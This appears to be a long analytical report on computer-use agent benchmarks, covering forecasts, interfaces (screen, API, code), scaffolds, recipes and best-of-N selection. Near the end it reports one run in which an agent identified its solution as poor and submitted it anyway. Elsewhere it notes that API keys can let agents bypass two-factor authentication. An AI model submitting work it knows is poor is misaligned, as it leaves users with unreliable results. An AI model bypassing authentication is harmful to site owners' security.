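The best system passed the human score of about 72% in December 2025, and the best model without extra channels passed it in April 2026. Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can also run code, scored 90.2% in a single run.

Developers' own results are broadly similar. Steel.dev's list, as of October 2026, has Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. The Claude Fable 5 score is an average over five runs and is close to the official 86.0%. The newest entry near the top, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro from September, is at 82.0%. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 78.7% for GPT-5.5, so by mid-2026 Google and OpenAI were both within about five points of Claude Opus 4.8.

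Part of the rise in Anthropic's own figures comes from changes to its test software. The company changed the tool that lets a model zoom in on the screen and set a new limit on how much the model could write per turn. After these changes, its reported score for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 78.5% in the new set-up, against 72.1% on the official leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, but in different set-ups. If the changes added about six points here too, they account for more than half of that 10.7-point gain.

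The series also allows a check on the S-curve and time-horizon calculations. For spring 2026, the S-curve gives 80%, and the time-horizon method gives 80% with a four-month doubling time or 65% with a seven-month one. The best official score at the end of April was 80.4%, which favours the faster doubling time. But this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because nobody had to commit to either calculation before the result was known.

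### Forecasts for 2026 and for voice

Scores on OSWorld-Verified are now too high for forecasts of them to be very informative. Any prediction between 80% and 100% for August 2026 would have been within about ten points of the best score, a smaller error than the 2025 survey's. Errors in the tasks may also keep scores from rising much further. Forecasts for *OSWorld 2.0* would be much more informative because agents still fail most of its tasks, but no public forecast of its scores seems to have attracted attention so far.

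In January 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, announced in the latter's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It included a question about the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects. This is the nearest thing to a 2026 forecast of computer use, though many of the projects also require design or other specialist skills. Manifold has a matching question, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31*. In early 2026, its odds implied a median of about 30% for the end of the year, with a 26% chance of a score below 20% and a 15% chance of a score of at least 60%. The question remains open until 31 December.

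The 2025 survey had no question about voice agents, and none of the forecasts in the first table covers speech. Fang and colleagues' prediction is too vague to grade. Measuring the accuracy of voice forecasts would require dated predictions on a benchmark such as *τ-Voice*.

### How many forecasts were there really?

The first table has seven rows but far fewer independent tests. Five rows share a single outcome, the best score of 2025. Metaculus and Manifold copied the survey's question, and Manifold also relied on AI Digest for the answer. Lifland helped to run the survey, decided how its questions resolved and co-wrote *AI 2027*. People who share information and assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, though none of this suggests that anyone adjusted a result to suit a forecast.

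The prediction sites also had few participants. Metaculus' final estimate, 71.9%, came from 12 forecasters. It was less than a percentage point from the outcome, but half of the probability in its June forecast lay outside the range from 63% to 82%, so the forecasters didn't claim such precision. The February odds on Manifold come from a small version of the market with cash prizes. Its implied median was also very close to the outcome, but traders gave the correct range only a 21% chance, compared with 14% if they had treated all seven ranges as equally likely.

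The forecasts erred in both directions. The survey's median was too low, Epoch AI's forecast and the step-count projection were too high, and *AI 2027*'s first figure was about a month early. A forecaster therefore can't correct the next prediction just by adding or subtracting a few points. Based on this record, an error of 10 to 15 points is reasonable to expect when forecasting a short-task benchmark about a year ahead. None of the forecasts extended much beyond a year, so they provide no direct evidence about accuracy over two or three years.

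## Does a better way of interacting with the browser raise performance?

Forecasts of a benchmark's best score combine every source of improvement, but Fang and colleagues specifically expected voice agents to do better with browser tools that bundle several actions into one. Testing this requires changing only the interface while keeping the model the same. In 2024, a better interface could more than double an agent's score. The strongest models of 2026 depend much less on the interface, and some do worse with one that looks more convenient.

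### Five ways to fill in a form

Suppose an agent has to change a delivery address on a shop's website. The form has three text fields, a drop-down list of countries and a Save button.

An agent that works with raw HTML reads the page's source code and gives commands such as "fill the field named postcode". The accessibility tree, which browsers produce for blind users' screen readers, is shorter than the HTML and has entries such as "textbox 14, Postcode". An agent that works from screenshots sees the page as a person does and outputs mouse coordinates and keystrokes. An agent that can write code fills in the whole form with one short program. Some sites also have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands for other software, which lets the agent send the new address in a single request without opening the page.

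| Interface | Actions | What the model reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 5 | All the source code, including layout and scripts | It picks a hidden field or one with a similar name |
| Accessibility tree | 5 | A list of labelled elements | The site's developers left a field unlabelled |
| Screenshots | 9 | A new image after each action | A click misses, or a pop-up covers the field |
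| Code | 1, after a look at the page | The source code or the tree, once | One wrong field name stops the program halfway |
| API | 1, after a look at the documentation | The documentation | The site has no command for changing addresses |

An agent using screenshots takes more actions because it has to click on a text field before typing and open the list before choosing a country. If every action worked 97% of the time and the agent never retried, it would complete the form 76% of the time from screenshots, 86% with the tree and 97% with a single API request. But one request with four correct values in the right format may be harder to produce than one click, so we can't tell which interface is best just by counting actions.

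### Two experiments from 2024

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o with three sets of tools on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites modelled on real ones. One agent browsed using the accessibility tree, another called the sites' APIs from Python, and a third could do both.

| Site | API commands | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
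| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | Same 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Copy of Reddit | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

The overall figures agree with the site-by-site scores to within 0.1 points when weighted by the number of tasks.

In one GitLab task, the agent has to count the changes a certain user made to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list of other people's changes until it ran out of steps, while the API agent found the answer with three lines of Python. On the shop's administration site, both agents failed to delete a product's negative reviews, because the API had no command for reviews and finding the product by browsing took too many steps. The third agent got the product's address from the API and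 deleted the reviews in the browser.

The API helped most where it was nearly complete. On the copy of Reddit, the API had only 18 commands at first, and the API agent completed 9.4% of the tasks. After the researchers added 13 more, modelled on the real site, the agent's success rate doubled to 18.9%.

In a sample of 100 tasks, Song and colleagues found that half were impossible with the API alone. The agent completed 33 of the other 50:

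$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{API covers the task}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{covered}) = 0.50 \times 0.66 = 0.33$$

Even a flawless model could therefore complete only about half the tasks with these APIs. Browsing has no such limit, so an API-only agent loses its advantage as models get better at using web pages.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the interface, because the API agent could also run its own code and used a different scaffold from the browsing agent.

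Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, improved how the agent interacts with the browser. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent completed 43.1% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 16.5% for a plain browsing agent. They removed actions the model often misused, such as hovering and jumping to a web address from memory. They also removed scrolling, because the agent tended to scroll up and down when it didn't know what to do, and showed it the whole page instead. They then merged duplicate entries in the tree representing each page, kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages in the model's input, and added two commands for making and abandoning plans.

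The improved agent read more text than the plain agent. It took 9.0 steps per task instead of 6.2, and each step contained about 2,900 tokens of page content instead of 2,200, so it read roughly 26,000 tokens per task instead of 14,000. Apparently it benefited from a clearer view of the page and more persistence, not from having less to read. The agent also had planning commands and selective memory, which are improvements to the scaffold, so not all of the 26.6-point gain came from the interface.

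Yang and colleagues' agent, which used only a browser, scored four points higher than the GPT-4o agent that had both a browser and APIs. The lead means little because the models differed and Yang and colleagues had corrected some scoring errors. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o's 14.8% understated what a model of that generation could do in a browser.

Within about three months, a model trained to use screens had overtaken both agents. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025 as the model behind Operator, scored 58.1% on WebArena using only the screen, mouse and keyboard, according to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Training had led to a higher score than the older models had reached with either API access or a redesigned page view.

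### The same model by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. It compared screen agents, which could use only the mouse and keyboard, with command agents, which had to use a library of ready-made text commands for each application and weren't allowed to edit files directly. Both kinds of agent had the same goal, starting state and scoring script for each task.

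All three models tested both ways did far better by screen than by command. GPT-5.4, for example, completed 59.1% of the tasks by screen and 24.3% by command. The best command agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

In a sample of 80 failures by the GPT-5.5 agent, 93.8% occurred because the library lacked a necessary command or a command didn't work as documented. When the researchers repaired the library, the agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. They treat this figure as an upper bound because they had used the scoring scripts to find what was missing. They didn't test GPT-5.5 by screen, so it's unclear whether it would have done better that way.

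*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62% of the tasks with code and a set of PowerPoint tools from Anthropic, while the three leading screen agents, one of which used the same model, completed 39–45%. People completed 80%. On the LibreOffice presentation tasks in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed 78.1% by screen and 9.4% by command. *PPT-Eval* gave the agent a well-developed toolkit, whereas Zhou and colleagues' benchmark gave it a library with large gaps. A programming interface can be much better or much worse than the screen, depending on how complete it is.

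The difference nearly disappears when one group builds both interfaces to do the same things. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) wrote programs for tasks such as navigating a simulated building and marking objects in a video. Google's Gemini Flash could operate these programs through on-screen buttons or text commands.

| Experiment | Model | By screen or page | By command or API |
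|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebArena | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| *PPT-Eval* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39–45% | 62% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, navigation | Gemini Flash | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, navigation with a guide | Gemini Flash | 63.4 | 67.4 |
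| Aggarwal and Welleck, 3D scenes | Gemini Flash | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, video | Gemini Flash | 94.6 | 95.8 |

None of the Gemini tasks takes place on a website, and screens that researchers design for an agent are probably easier to use than commercial ones. But Aggarwal and Welleck cite other work that supports the same conclusion. In their earlier research, the gap between screen-only and API-assisted agents narrowed from one generation of Claude to the next. In a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, the strongest agents did at least as well using the screen as using APIs.

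The format of a programming interface also affects performance. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model the same functions, either as text commands or as tools described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The small model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP in a simulated household, but 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP in a simulated shop. Because switching to MCP lowered the score by about 37 points on one benchmark and raised it by about 5 on the other, a result from one benchmark is a poor basis for predicting a new tool's effect elsewhere, at least for small models.

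Programming interfaces usually save time even when they don't raise the success rate. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task when it used the screen and 254 seconds when it used commands. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* claims a much larger difference in cost, but it is based on a single task, and Reflex has a commercial interest in the result.

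### Code and screen on OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified's category for models without extra channels also excludes most scaffolds, so the gap between the best model in that category and the best system overall is a poor measure of what code adds. In July 2025, for example, the best system was o3 in a scaffold that used only the screen.

Yutori's copy of the results records separately whether each agent could run code, which allows a better comparison:

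| Up to | Best with code | Best without code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | 53.1% | 56.0% | −2.9 |
| End of October 2025 | 69.9% | 62.9% | +7.0 |
| End of December 2025 | 72.6% | 67.1% | +5.5 |
| End of March 2026 | 74.5% | 72.1% | +2.4 |
| End of April 2026 | 78.3% | 80.4% | −2.1 |
| End of June 2026 | 83.6% | 80.4% | +3.2 |
| 7 August 2026 | 90.2% | 86.0% | +4.2 |

The two largest leads for code came from an agent that chose the best of ten attempts at each task. Among agents that made only one attempt per task, the difference falls to +0.5 points in October and −1.1 in December. The latest lead of 4.2 points is about 15 tasks. Each score comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

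Even this comparison mixes the effects of interface and model, since the best agent with code rarely used the same model as the best one without. A few entries do share a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in a scaffold from the company Pointer that could run code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.1% in a screen-only scaffold and 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% in three single-attempt scaffolds with code. Those three scores span 10.3 points, and the best of them is 9.2 points above the screen-only score, so the rest of the scaffold matters at least as much as access to code.

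The accessibility tree more than doubled GPT-4V's score in 2024, but it has almost disappeared from the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. Only one system that scored above 35% used it. That system, AutoGLM-OS, scored 47.3% with the tree in August 2025, and a version without it scored 48.0% a month later. The developers may have improved the model in between, but they evidently no longer needed the tree.

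Results that developers report themselves also show that screen-only agents can now score very well. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that sees only screenshots and has no access to page structure, a command line or APIs. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified and 88.4% on the tasks in the Chrome browser. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a related system that mixes screen actions with text commands, and it scored 79.5%. The two systems use different models, so the comparison doesn't show that the commands lowered the score.

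The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's scores on Online-Mind2Web. The model scored far higher with a specialised interface than in one group's test with ordinary screenshots. But its best score also came from a test with screenshots, so something other than the interface must account for much of the difference.

### Are inaccurate clicks still the main problem?

Xie and colleagues found that more than 75% of the failures they examined involved inaccurate clicks. The models usually chose a button but gave the wrong coordinates for it. This suggested that a tool for clicking accurately would raise scores sharply, though some of those tasks might still have failed, since an agent that misses a button may also have the wrong plan.

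*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long desktop tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, most of which depend on earlier ones. A language model judged whether each action brought the agent closer to its current subgoal. This table shows the share of actions that did and the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

| Model | All actions | Clicks | Drags | Keyboard | Tasks completed |
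|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4% | 83.1% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.5% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.7% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

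These percentages can't be compared directly with Xie and colleagues' 75%, which is a share of failed tasks, not of actions. A click can also hit its target and still be useless because the target was the wrong one. The judge also agreed with people less closely about progress than about whether a subgoal was complete.

For all eight closed models that Wang and colleagues tested, clicks were more likely to help than the average action. Dragging is still much less reliable for most of them. Clicking remains a serious weakness for two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. The researchers describe MiniMax M3 trying to close a window and missing the button.

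A comparison of two Claude models suggests that better pointing would now add little to the performance of frontier models. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the share of useful clicks rose by 6 percentage points and the share of useful drags by 33, but the share of tasks completed rose by only one point, or about three tasks. The newer model needed a third fewer steps per task, 67 instead of 99. The older model had apparently been missing, retrying and eventually succeeding, so more accurate pointing mostly saved time.

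Zhou and colleagues' analysis of failures is consistent with this. In a sample of 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 to complete tasks by screen, 38.7% were mainly failures to find or reach the right control. The other 61.3% were errors in carrying out the procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. Zhou and colleagues gave each attempt only one main cause, while Xie and colleagues counted every failure that involved a bad click, so the true decline is probably smaller than the apparent drop from 75% to 39%.

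Many of the remaining failures happen because the agent doesn't notice that an action had no effect. Dong and colleagues describe an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. A more precise pointer or a bundled command wouldn't help an agent that doesn't check what its last action did.

### Where the prediction held

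Fang and colleagues' prediction fits GPT-4o, the model they used, very well. In the same month as their study, better tools raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 14.8% to 38.9%. Later results support the prediction when the new tool is complete and well made, as in *PPT-Eval*, but contradict it when the tool has gaps, as in Zhou and colleagues' library of commands.

Newer models can do much of what the extra tools did for older ones, so a forecaster who projects the trend in screen-only scores and then adds the 2024 gain from tools would count part of the improvement twice.

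Many websites also offer agents no API, or only a partial one. Song and colleagues give Amazon as an example of a shop with no shopping API. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that site APIs allow far fewer actions than the pages do. It also points out that an agent with a powerful API key can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication, which gives site owners a reason to restrict access. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of the web tasks through the screen and none through commands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using structured commands where they are adequate and the screen everywhere else.

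The 2024 scam tasks mostly fall under "everywhere else", because an agent that logs in as a bank's customer can usually do only what the bank's website allows. Tools that bundle clicks and typing could help on these tasks, since they work without special support from the site. But none of these experiments measures the effect of bundling alone.

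## How much do scaffolding, prompting and extra attempts add, and does the gain last?

Besides improving the interface, developers can raise a score without changing the model by writing better instructions, including stored recipes for particular jobs. They can also add a loop in which the agent plans its work and checks the result of each action, or run the agent several times on the same task and submit only one attempt. Such changes can add more than 30 percentage points for one model and almost nothing for another.

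### Three scaffolds on a Mac

In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffolds on 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. They started with 169 tasks and made four versions of each, with different details and wording. Agents could take at most 50 steps per task, and scripts scored the results.

The study tested eight general-purpose models in each of three scaffolds. The plain one gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Agent S3 adds separate components for planning, reviewing progress, writing code and finding things on the screen. OpenClaw runs inside the Mac and adds memory, web search and a library of recipes.

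| Model | Screen only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.6% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 14.5% | 28.6% | 26.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19 points below GPT-5.4 with screen control alone but 13 points above it in OpenClaw, so testing only screen control would not have predicted the ranking in OpenClaw. Fu and colleagues suggest that Claude benefits more from a scaffold. The screen-only set-up may also have suited Claude unusually poorly. It gave the three commercial models one shared prompt, which asked for Python code with screen coordinates, and Claude took 27 steps per task, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4. In Anthropic's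 own test on OSWorld, the same Claude model scored 72.7%, much higher than its screen-only score. The tasks were different, but a gap that large suggests that part of Claude's 34.5-point gain in OpenClaw came from replacing a prompt that didn't suit it.

The gain was small or negative for the strongest and weakest models in the table. GPT-5.4 needed little help, and the two InternVL models weren't capable enough to use the scaffold. They couldn't produce tool calls in the format OpenClaw requires and completed no tasks.

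### What the recipes contributed

OpenClaw's recipe for Apple Notes explains how to create and edit notes with a text command, so a recipe can change the interface an agent uses as well as its instructions. Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to these recipes. To check this, they separated the tasks covered by a recipe from the rest.

| Model | Recipe: screen only | Recipe: OpenClaw | No recipe: screen only | No recipe: OpenClaw |
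|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 89.4% | 16.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 77.9% | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 80.6% | 13.8% | 43.1% |

On tasks without a recipe, five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw than with the screen alone. GPT-5.4 lost about 12 points on these tasks, but gained about 10 on tasks with a recipe. Claude and Gemini gained almost as much without a recipe as with one.

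The percentages fit a split of 376 tasks with a recipe, 160 without one and 140 that involve several applications. The researchers seem to have left the last group out of this comparison because it was unclear whether a recipe covered those tasks. If that split is right, Claude completed 233 more tasks in OpenClaw than with the screen alone, and 126 of them had a recipe. But Claude also made most of this improvement in Agent S3, which has no recipes. It completed 46 more tasks in OpenClaw than in Agent S3: 19 more with a recipe, 5 fewer without one, and 32 more that involve several applications.

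Web search may explain some of those 32. In tasks with several applications, some checkpoints required outside information. Claude met 35% of these with Agent S3 and 75% with OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 met slightly more than half with either, so search can't explain OpenClaw's lead for every model. For Claude, at least, recipes explain only part of that lead.

The benchmark also suits OpenClaw's library unusually well. Eleven of the 25 applications have the same name as one of its recipes, including niche tools such as GifGrep, which searches for animated images. If a share $c$ of a user's tasks has a recipe, GPT-5.4's expected gain from OpenClaw, in percentage points, is

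$$10.4c - 11.9(1 - c)$$

which is positive only when recipes cover more than about 53% of the tasks. At 20% coverage, the model would lose about 7 points. A recipe gain measured on one set of tasks therefore can't simply be added to a score on another.

Scoring may slightly favour the OpenClaw scaffold. As a final check on the scoring scripts, the researchers read the logs of every task Claude attempted in OpenClaw, so they could have missed a script that wrongly rejected some other agent's method.

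### Solved once or solved every time

In OpenClaw, Claude solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% in all four. These figures and the others of this kind are whole multiples of 1/169, so each of the four attempts was probably at a different version of the task. If so, the gap between the two figures reflects changes in wording and details as well as chance.

Claude solved about 59% of the tasks on every attempt, 15% on none and 27% on only some. If every task had the same 73.7% chance of success on every attempt, it would have solved 99.5% at least once and only 30% every time. GPT-5.4 solved nearly as many tasks as Claude at least once, 82.8%, but only 38.5% every time. An agent that could recognise its successful attempts would gain most on the tasks with mixed results, and GPT-5.4 has more of those.

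### Choosing among attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at a task. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. But if the software then submits one of the ten at random, the chance of success is still 50%.

To do better, the software needs a checker. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success on one attempt, $t$ the chance that the checker accepts a successful attempt, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a failed one. If the software keeps trying until the checker accepts an attempt, then

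$$P(\text{submitted attempt succeeds}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1 - p)f}$$

If an agent succeeds on half its attempts ($p = 0.5$) and the checker accepts 90% of successes ($t = 0.9$) and 10% of failures ($f = 0.1$), then 90% of the accepted attempts are successes. If the checker accepts 90% of successes and failures alike, that share stays at 50%, however many attempts the agent makes. Even a good checker is of limited use when success is rare. With $p = 0.02$ and the original values of $t$ and $f$, only about 16% of the accepted attempts are successes.

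*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate selector on OSWorld. The researchers ran Agent S3 ten times on each task from the same starting state. For every action, a language model compared the screen before and after and described what had changed. It was also given a marker showing where the agent clicked and an enlarged view of the result. Another model then read the ten accounts side by side and chose one attempt, and the official script scored only that attempt. The researchers first called the method "behavior best-of-N" and later renamed it Behavior Judge.

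With GPT-5 Mini, single attempts succeeded 49.8% of the time. Selecting from ten attempts using a version of WebJudge, the automatic judge from Online-Mind2Web, to rate each one separately raised this to 50.4%. Comparing accounts of the attempts side by side raised it to 60.2%. The attempts were equally good in both cases, so the 9.8-point difference came from the selector. A selector that compared only screenshots reached 56.0%, so the form of the accounts also mattered.

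For the full GPT-5, the published figures show how much of the possible gain the selector captured. Ten attempts produced both successes and failures on 159 of the 361 tasks, or 44%. The selector chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of these, and its overall score was 69.9%, which implies that all ten attempts succeeded on about 35% of tasks. With $s$ as the selector's accuracy on the mixed tasks,

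$$\text{score} \approx 0.354 + 0.440s$$

| Selector | Accuracy on mixed tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62% | 62.6% |
| Behavior Judge | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| Perfect | 100% | 79.4% |

Behavior Judge therefore captured a little over two-fifths of the available gain. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put its accuracy on the mixed tasks at 92.8% after a manual review. But they rechecked only the choices that the scripts had marked as failures, so any false passes still counted as correct.

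Adding more kinds of agent doesn't necessarily help, because it can make successful attempts harder to select. With four attempts split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, and the selector scored 71.6%. With one attempt from each of four models, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the selector scored only 68.4%.

Many real tasks don't allow this method. The researchers note that parallel attempts can interfere with each other when they share an email account or a shopping cart. An agent that made ten attempts at a bank transfer could send the money several times, and an agent on the phone can't hold the same conversation ten times and keep the best one.

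### Where the 72.6% came from

This method almost certainly produced the 72.6% result used to resolve the forecasts for the end of 2025. Simular (2025), the company behind Agent S3, announced the result on 16 December, though the release notes for its *Agent S* date it to 15 December. The system made five attempts with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude wrote the accounts of the attempts, and GPT-5 chose among them.

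Simular presented the result as better than the human score of 72.36%. The lead is less than one task out of 361, and the company had picked this pair of models after comparing several combinations on OSWorld itself.

The run that produced this score may also have exceeded the forecasting question's cost limit, which was what a person would earn for the same task. GPT-5 attempts cost an average of $0.72 each, so the five attempts alone cost about $3.60 per task. A person who takes OSWorld's median time of 112 seconds would have to earn about $116 an hour to cost as much. The best official result from a single attempt per task was 67.1% at the time. If that had been the outcome, the survey's median forecast of 60% would have been 7 points too low instead of almost 13.

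### The case that tests understate ability

A test at release may understate what a model will eventually do if people can add a scaffold later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure by how much. It covers five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several solutions, and further training on better data.

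To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute $C$ and then gives it a web browser. If a model without a browser would need compute $C'$ to do equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the browser improved performance as much as using five times the training compute would have. Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but made the model about 200 times as expensive to run. The one-time cost of further training was typically below 1% of the original training cost.

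Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds for one narrow kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with many kinds. They didn't know how large the combined gains would be or how the gains would change with larger models. They still concluded that developers should apply protective measures before a model tests as dangerous, to leave a margin for later enhancements.

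Results from 2025 and 2026 support a similar rough estimate, in months of progress instead of compute. This table converts each rise in log-odds to months by dividing it by 1.67 a year, the growth rate estimated from OSWorld's early scores.

| Change, with the same model | Before | After | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, older Agent S2 to Agent S3 (OSWorld) | 48.8% | 62.6% | 4.0 months |
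| GPT-5, one attempt to the best of ten (OSWorld) | 62.6% | 69.9% | 2.4 months |
| GPT-5 Mini, one attempt to the best of ten (OSWorld) | 49.8% | 60.2% | 3.0 months |
| GPT-5.4, screen only to OpenClaw (macOS) | 58.4% | 60.7% | 0.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen only to OpenClaw (macOS) | 39.2% | 73.7% | 10.6 months |

The macOS rows assume that scores there rise as fast as on OSWorld, which nobody has established. Even so, testing with screen control alone would have understated Claude's ability by most of a year's progress, but GPT-5.4's by very little.

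### The case that better models absorb the gain

Some enhancements from 2023 are now built into models. Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training compute. Reasoning models now work through problems this way by default, so the prompt no longer adds that gain.

An old scaffold can lower a new model's score. Agent S2 had a separate planner that set subgoals for the rest of the agent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it, GPT-5's score rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, and the time per task fell by half. They argue that current models can keep track of a short plan themselves, and that a separate planner's subgoals can go out of date. The remaining 4.7 points of Agent S3's improvement over Agent S2 came when they let the agent hand part of a task to a coding agent.

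Training can also produce a gain similar to that from extra attempts. In *SCALECUA* (2026), reinforcement learning on generated tasks whose results software could verify raised a 9-billion-parameter model's OSWorld score from 41.8% to 68.7%, close to the 69.9% that GPT-5 reached with ten attempts and a selector. The similar scores don't show that the small model learned what the selector contributed, and training on tasks similar to OSWorld's may help less on other tasks.

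On the official OSWorld-Verified results, the best model without extra channels had reached 72.1% by the end of March 2026, nearly matching Simular's ten-attempt score from December. The best system of any kind led the best such model by 12.1 points in July 2025, but that lead had disappeared by April 2026, when a specialised model held both records. By August there was a lead again, of 4.2 points. The same gap in points is a bigger difference near the top of the scale, and in log-odds the August lead was 0.41, not far below the 0.49 of July 2025. Each of these leads equals about three months of progress. Models caught up with the older systems, but developers then found new ways to get more out of the newer models.

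Evidence from software tasks better supports the idea that elaborate scaffolds add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own scaffolds with two commercial coding agents. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop called ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and rates them before each step, and in OpenAI's Codex. It then resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

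The commercial agents' longer instructions, which include keeping a to-do list, didn't give them a clear advantage. Their design may have hurt their results, because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its set-up of the two products was rough and that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5-Codex, might suit Codex better, though it doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

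The comparison suggests that, for software tasks, replacing a reasonable scaffold with a more elaborate one adds little. It doesn't show how much any of the four set-ups adds to a bare model, because all of them were competent scaffolds. It also involves no clicking or web pages.

Tournaments for AI forecasting bots show that conclusions about scaffolds can depend on the choice of models. After its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than the scaffold. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, from the autumn tournament, reports that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. These findings are compatible because the model explains most of the differences in results when some bots use much weaker models than others, but the scaffold explains more of them when all the models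 are strong.

The two positions are mostly about different questions. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should allow for better scaffolds, because people can build them while the model is still in use. A forecast of next year's best score doesn't necessarily need the same allowance.

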